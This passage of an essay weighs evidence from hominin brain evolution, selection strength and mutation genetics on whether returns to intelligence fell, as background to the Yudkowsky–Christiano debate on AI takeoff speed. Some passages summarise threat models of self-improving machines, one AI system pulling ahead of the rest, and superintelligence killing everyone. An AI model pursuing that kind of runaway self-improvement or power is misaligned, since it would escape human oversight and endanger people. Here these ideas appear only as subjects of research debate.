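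#### What was selection acting on?

Even a real rise in the score might not mean that people became more intelligent. Hawks notes that a score built from living people may predict poorly in ancient people, because it often relies on markers near the variants that affect the trait, and the correlation between markers and variants differs between populations. People in the Bronze Age did not have years of schooling, and the same variants may have had different effects in their environment.

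The variants that raise the schooling, income and test scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes. Selection for lower body fat, for example, could therefore have raised these scores as a side effect, much as selection on bodies can enlarge brains. Akbari and colleagues also split the schooling score into variants connected with cognitive skills and those connected with other qualities that help people stay in education. Both parts rose, but the researchers could not tell which had changed more.

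The score for brain volume showed no trend, although brain volume and schooling share some of their genetics. This does not support Hawks's inference from skulls that selection favored smaller brains. If cognition improved during this period, it did so without an increase in brain size.

### From 3 million to 200,000 years ago

No ancient DNA study has yet followed selection through the period when most brain growth happened. In The Debrief's *10,000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* (2026), Reich calls the time between 1 and 2 million years ago "the most important period in human evolution", and hopes we can at least learn general lessons about selection from recent periods. Sweeps from that earlier time finished long ago, and new mutations have since restored the diversity around them.

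Genetic differences between species reveal little about when selection was strongest. Even if geneticists could identify every useful brain mutation that spread in our lineage, comparing living humans with chimpanzees would not show whether those mutations spread at a steady rate, in two bursts or mostly near the end. Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes only help divide the mutations into those that spread before our lineages separated and those that spread after. That separation happened too late to distinguish mutations that spread as brain size increased in early *Homo erectus* from those that spread during the pause that followed.

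The selection behind brain growth may also have been too weak to leave a visible effect on any one gene. At the fossil average of 0.00018 standard deviations per generation, a variant that enlarged the brain by a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 10 cubic centimetres, would have had an advantage of 0.000018. In a breeding population of 10,000, chance outweighs selection when the advantage is below about 0.00005. Brains could still grow, because a slight bias across thousands of variants adds up, but each variant would have spread or disappeared mostly by chance. Selection on the typical variant detected by Akbari and colleagues was nearly 500 times as strong.

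A larger supply of mutations could also explain faster brain growth in later hominins. If a population grew from 10,000 to 30,000, three times as many useful mutations would appear in each generation. Where a shortage of such mutations had limited evolution, brains could improve up to three times as fast, even if selection was no stronger and each mutation was no more likely to be useful. Testing this would require estimates of the breeding population at each stage and dates for the mutations.

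## Whether stronger selection could hide falling returns

If selection for intelligence strengthened among hominins, cognition could have kept improving at the same pace even as improvements became harder to evolve. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably strengthened, but argues that returns cannot have fallen far, because mutations with very small advantages would hardly ever have spread.

### How a mutation's advantage affects its spread

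A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene has a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000. Since ln(500,000) is about 13.1, the gene takes 2 × 13.1/0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread. This table extends the example to smaller advantages, assuming 25 years per generation.

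| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 22 million |

A mutation with a thousandth of the original advantage would take longer to spread than hominins have existed. Yudkowsky concludes that if the fitness gain from each step fell that far, the adaptation would not evolve at all, rather than evolve more slowly.

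He uses this to rule out the combination of very strong selection on hominin brains, steeply falling gains per mutation, and only a small gap in cognition between chimpanzees and humans. If gains were that small, hardly anything would have evolved. Anyone who believes selection was very strong should therefore find it plausible that humans are vastly cleverer than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky allows for one exception. Sexual selection may have rewarded small cognitive advantages with disproportionately large gains in reproduction. A machine trying to work out how proteins fold gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better. The more sexual selection there was, the less we can infer about such a machine from the advantages that mutations gave hominins.

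### Smaller gains with larger rewards

The exception is wider than sexual selection. A mutation's advantage depends both on how much cognition it adds and on how much each unit of cognition helps reproduction:

*s* = β*a*

Here *a* is the amount of cognition that the mutation adds, and β is the selection gradient on cognition. If β is 1 percent, a mutation that adds one unit has a 1 percent advantage. If β rises to 4 percent, a mutation that adds a quarter of a unit has the same advantage and spreads just as easily. Yudkowsky's formulas therefore set a minimum for β*a* but not for *a*.

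That minimum is also low. Mutations with advantages of 3 percent and 0.03 percent could both have spread within 3 million years, so the advantage of a typical mutation could have fallen a hundredfold. The pace of progress limits the decline more tightly. If *M* new helpful mutations appear in each generation, a fraction 2β*a* of them eventually spread, and each adds *a*:

pace = *M* × 2β*a* × *a* = 2*M*β*a*²

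The gain per mutation is squared because smaller improvements add less and are also more likely to disappear.

Suppose β rises from 1 percent to 8 percent while *a* falls from 1 unit to half a unit. The advantage of a typical mutation then rises from 1 percent to 4 percent. Out of every hundred helpful mutations, eight now spread instead of two, and together they add 4 units of cognition instead of 2. Progress is twice as fast even though each mutation adds half as much. But selection is eight times as strong, so returns per unit of selection have fallen to a quarter.

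Yudkowsky still has a good reply. To keep the pace steady, β must grow with the inverse square of *a*, so a steep fall in the gain per mutation requires an enormous rise in selection:

| Increase in β | Gain per mutation at the same pace, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 58% |
| 11-fold | 30% |
| 100-fold | 10% |
| 1,000-fold | 3% |

In Reed and colleagues' example, moving all the selection on ten traits onto cognition raises the selection gradient on cognition about threefold, and the gradient can't exceed about eleven times its starting value. For stronger selection to hide a tenfold fall in the gain per mutation, selection on cognition would have to have started much weaker than in that example. These figures also assume that a unit of cognition means the same thing in *Australopithecus* and in *Homo sapiens*, and nobody has a scale that guarantees this.

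However, improvement can also become harder if helpful mutations become rarer while each one still adds as much as before. Suppose one birth in a million used to bring a useful change to the brain, and later only one in 3 million does. A threefold rise in either β or population size makes up for this completely. No squared term limits the decline here. Yudkowsky's formulas thus make it unlikely that successful mutations became much less valuable, but the number of failures per success could have grown.

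The formulas also need adjusting for very weak selection. By the earlier estimate, a mutation that added 10 cubic centimetres of brain might have had an advantage of only 0.000018, too small to outweigh chance in a population of 10,000. Such mutations can still spread, mostly by luck. If helpful and harmful ones of the same size are equally common, slightly more of the helpful ones spread, and the average improves at a pace proportional to β*a*², as before. So tiny improvements can accumulate, contrary to Yudkowsky's conclusion that they would not evolve. But harmful mutations are probably more common, so the same progress requires stronger selection.

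Falling gains would slow a self-improving machine less than they slow evolution. Evolution loses most useful mutations by chance, while an engineer who can test every change could keep all the useful ones. Progress would then be proportional to the gain from each change, *a*, instead of *a*², so halving the gain would halve the pace instead of quartering it.

Stronger selection can improve cognition without any new design, through a process the researcher Carl Shulman described in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. New mutations damage every part of the body in every generation, and selection most quickly removes those that most affect survival and reproduction. If a harmful version of a gene arises with probability *u* and lowers cognition by *a* per copy, its frequency settles near *u*/(β*a*). People carry two copies of most genes, so the harmful version lowers average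 cognition by about 2*u*/β. Doubling the strength of selection, β, halves this loss. That would raise average intelligence, but it would happen only once and would not show that better designs were easy to find.

### Outdoing others or solving problems

A rise in β is positional if the reward for being cleverer than other people grows, for instance because mates become choosier or rivalry fiercer. It is productive if the same amount of thinking achieves more, for instance because hominins have better tools and more knowledge to think with. A useful technique can bring in food even when everyone knows it, but not everyone can be cleverer than their rivals for a mate.

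Suppose β quadruples and the gain per mutation halves. The pace stays the same, because 4 × ½² is 1. If the rise in β is purely positional, each mutation improves practical problem-solving half as much as before. If it is purely productive, the improvement doubles, because each mutation adds half as much cognition but each unit is four times as useful. Skulls would look the same in both cases, so a rise in positional rewards could hide a real decline in how much each mutation improves practical problem-solving. A rise in productive rewards could also benefit a machine that solves problems.

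Shulman's explanation is mainly about what intelligence let hominins produce. In his view, language and technology made brains much more useful. Hominins could learn from knowledgeable people how to hunt and make fires, which helped them feed their brains. This made it worthwhile to grow a larger brain, spend longer as a child and pay more attention to others. He points to Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. Once hominins gained techniques faster than they lost them, their populations grew and intelligence became still more useful.

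But if knowledge made brains more useful, part of humanity's success is due to knowledge rather than better brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in another interview with Patel that raw intelligence was not the reason humans succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this point. He notes that humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and that if we attribute more of the Moon landing to population size or writing, we can attribute less of it to improvements in the individual brain.

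The benefit of accumulated knowledge may also have been a one-time gain, since going from none to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes the technological gap between chimpanzees and humans as a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated. Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just crossed the threshold. They pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, while machines could copy a skill perfectly or make thousands of copies of their best thinker. He also asks why printing seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech if the important step had already happened.

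Printing shows that better communication can keep bringing benefits. Brains hardly changed when printing arrived, so it isn't evidence that better brains do the same. A machine with access to human knowledge would start with most of the benefit that hominins gained over two million years. Its own improvements would become more valuable only if knowledge continued to make thinking more productive.

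### Why no other species came close

Yudkowsky has other evidence against falling returns. If each step towards human intelligence had been much harder than the last, he would expect other species to have nearly caught up. Full grammar, for example, would have taken far longer to evolve than protolanguage (speech without complex grammar), and in that time chimpanzees should have begun to use protolanguage themselves. Instead, humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of the others.

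This prediction depends on other species having been under similar selection. Suppose cognition equals the square root of cumulative selection, so returns keep falling. A lineage with 4 units of selection reaches a level of 2, and one with 100 units reaches 10. Falling returns slow the second lineage's gains, but the first catches up only if selection on it continues. If β rose in hominins and stayed low in chimpanzees, a large gap could open despite falling returns.

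Shulman gives several reasons why selection for intelligence might have stayed weak in other species. Whales have large brains but no hands, so intelligence is less useful to them. Some monkeys crack shellfish with stones, but they don't actively teach one another, and their groups easily lose techniques. For small animals, a long childhood is also too dangerous. An animal with an even chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving for 30 months, so most would die before they could use what they had learned in a childhood that long. These differences could explain why humans have no close competitor, even if the returns to intelligence were not high.

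*Homo sapiens* had close competitors, the large-brained Neanderthals, until about 40,000 years ago. This is only weak evidence for falling returns, because their ancestors and ours shared most of the earlier brain growth. But it makes the present gap between humans and other living species less informative, because part of that gap exists only because the species in between died out. Poisonous species rarely compete for the same food and territory, so one species need not replace the others.

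### Brains like enlarged chimpanzee brains

Human brains have much the same general structure as chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky notes that this might seem surprising if selection on hominin brains was a thousand times as strong as before, which might have produced a complex new organ. His explanation is that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, and it cannot favour a mutation C that needs both until B is common too.

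In Yudkowsky's example, one mutation takes 875 generations to spread. If the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees 6 million years ago, about 240,000 generations have passed since then. That allows at most about 270 such steps in a row, assuming the next useful mutation was always available. Stronger selection speeds up each step and lets more independent improvements spread at once, but a long sequence still takes time. The resemblance between human and chimpanzee brains is therefore compatible with strong selection, as Yudkowsky says, but is not evidence against falling returns.

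Elsewhere in his 2013 report, Yudkowsky calls human intelligence the icing on a chimpanzee cake. If a small change in design produced a large change in ability, returns were high at that stage. Shulman gives similar evidence from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the neurons in dissolved brains and describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Shulman compares a larger brain and a longer childhood to a larger AI model and longer training.

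Brains with a similar overall structure can still be wired differently in important ways. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* disputes that the human frontal cortex is exceptional, but notes its strong connections with the cerebellum, a region behind and below it that helps control movement and well-practised routines. Some researchers think the two evolved together over the last million years, letting the cerebellum take over familiar tasks. Nobody knows how many mutations such changes required, so the resemblance between human and chimpanzee brains does not show how much a typical mutation improved cognition.

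### Do growing brains prove good returns?

Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking brings little benefit, or extra neurons add little thinking, selection should favour a smaller brain that saves energy. But hominin brains grew as they became more efficient. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, as when more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it. Yudkowsky infers that extra neurons still added significant cognition, and that extra cognition still added significant fitness.

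A simple model shows how much this inference depends on β. Suppose every doubling of a brain's effective size adds the same amount of cognition, which means that returns on size diminish steeply. Let *n* be the amount of brain tissue, *e* its efficiency, and *k* the loss of fitness caused by each unit of tissue:

fitness = β ln(*en*) − *kn*

The best brain size is where the benefit of another unit of tissue, β/*n*, equals the burden of maintaining it, *k*, so *n* = β/*k*. Efficiency isn't in this formula, so a more efficient brain stays the same size. But if β triples or *k* falls to a third, the best size triples. Brains can therefore grow despite steeply diminishing returns if intelligence becomes more useful or brain tissue becomes easier to feed.

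Yudkowsky draws a safer conclusion from the limited increase in brain size. Some people argue that an intelligence explosion in machines is impossible because each step in intelligence would need exponentially more computing power. Hominins reached human intelligence without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size, so the requirement cannot have been that extreme in their case. This holds whatever happened to β, but returns could still have declined moderately.

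According to Shulman, the advantages and drawbacks of greater intelligence have been closely balanced in recent history. Doubling the size of the human brain would raise its energy use from 20 percent to 40 percent of the body's present total. For most of history, that extra energy could instead have helped people survive famine or fight infection. From the weak correlation between brain size and cognitive ability, Shulman estimates that the doubling would raise ability by about two standard deviations. This estimate is very rough because it extends a pattern among ordinary people to brains far outside the normal range. But the comparison shows how brain growth could stop even though intelligence was still useful.

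### Whether selection favoured different skills

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses changing selection to reach a different conclusion about machines. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but less sudden than the explosion Yudkowsky expects. The leap from chimpanzees to humans seems to support Yudkowsky, because a fairly small change in brains was followed by an enormous change in abilities.

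Christiano replies that chimpanzees were mostly not selected for designing technology, doing science or building up shared knowledge, because their reproductive success depends little on these skills. Simple changes that would have greatly improved the skills might therefore have gone unused for a long time. Sharing knowledge also helps the group much more than the individual who shares it, and selection acts mainly on individuals. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow more smoothly.

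If he is right, many easy improvements were still available to the first hominins because there had been little earlier selection for them. When β for these skills rose, the first mutations would have brought unusually large gains. Returns could then have fallen as the easy improvements ran out. A rapid start would therefore be poor evidence of how fast cognition improves after long selection for the same skills.

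Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He concentrated on culture and asked why other animals have so little of it, given that chimpanzees already have fairly good general and social skills. He gave rough probabilities for three explanations:

| Main reason other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Such skills are not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% |
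| Selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| They are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15% |

Only a lack of direct selection clearly supports Christiano's argument. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners may receive false information or fail to return a favour. Selection on individuals might therefore not favour traits that would benefit the whole group. But Ngo points out that other kinds of helpful behaviour evolved despite these obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. If early culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is odd that it did not develop in the same way.

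If culture instead becomes useful only once animals are clever enough to copy accurately, a small increase in general ability could suddenly make culture much more useful. The same could happen in AI even if developers aimed for usefulness from the start. Ngo also thinks developers will probably neglect some simple improvements. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described their limits. Developers may also train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. He called Christiano's argument "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing".

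Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, replied that Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. Shah said that simple changes must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. He took Christiano's point to be that selection had not favoured cultural ability, which did not depend on how good natural selection was at finding improvements. Ngo then asked what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. He leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as human evolution. Shah expected it to be much smoother, provided the breeder also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture.

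Shah compared natural selection to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of earlier training. The student's algebra improves suddenly only because they had not been trying to learn it before. Ngo answered that culture is eventually very good for reproduction, so one can equally describe natural selection as favouring fitness but overlooking a way to increase it. Shah did not find that description useful, and asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly better culture would have more children.

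Simulations of cultural evolution partly support both Shah and Ngo. In those by Gavrilets and Vose and by Muthukrishna and colleagues, a lone good copier gains little or nothing until others know something worth copying, which agrees with Shah's doubt about the lone monkey. But once enough knowledge exists, copying becomes much more valuable, which is the kind of sudden change Ngo had in mind. The models therefore don't show that breeding for culture would have made its growth smooth. They are evidence against constant selection for cultural skills, an idea both sides also reject.

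#### Yudkowsky's reply in 2021

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that general ability should develop somewhat differently when designers aim for it. But he thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance, by noting that AI development differs from evolution and then assuming that AI progress would be smooth. He thought we can still learn something from human evolution about which minds are possible.

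Selection favoured hominins who could chip hand axes, make water pouches and outwit one another. The resulting brains could also design nuclear reactors, although no hominin had needed one. Natural selection works by adding relatively few genes. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce ability across a huge range of tasks, whether or not selection favoured that range.

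This is a good answer to part of the worry about positional rewards. Even if hominins became cleverer mainly to outdo their rivals, the abilities they gained could be useful for science. But a positional reward would still have raised β, so each mutation could have improved cognition less than its advantage suggests.

Yudkowsky's reply also does not settle how returns changed over time. One small change could have had enormous effects even if returns later fell. And "not very many" genes may still be a lot. Hawks suggests that selection may have favoured a third of the 40,000 amino acid differences between humans and chimpanzees. If it did, and half of those changes happened in our lineage, that is more than 6,000 favoured changes, not counting any in regulatory DNA. Most of them probably had little to do with the brain, but even a small share would be hundreds of changes with effects of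 unknown size.

#### Later versions of the debate

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* addresses a related argument. Natural selection produced brains that learn within a lifetime, and human civilisation then advanced far faster than genes could change. Some people expect AI training likewise to produce an inner learning process that quickly outruns the training itself. Pope argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. His argument is close to Christiano's reply, but it concerns how minds learn more than which skills selection favoured.

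Shulman uses evolution mainly as evidence that human intelligence is possible, since blind search produced it once, and less as a measure of returns. He thinks much of the result came from enlarging a primate brain and giving it more time to learn. The predators, famines and long childhoods that limited other animals do not limit AI systems in the same way. His argument would still hold if the gain per mutation fell moderately, because he expects AI developers to keep supplying more computing power and better algorithms.

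Yudkowsky's more recent work also depends less on the evolutionary curve. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, still compares a possible AI breakthrough to humanity's separation from other animals. It suggests that any of a dozen missing pieces might let one AI system pull away from the rest. But Yudkowsky and Soares say their main conclusion, that building artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on such a threshold or on how quickly AI takes off.
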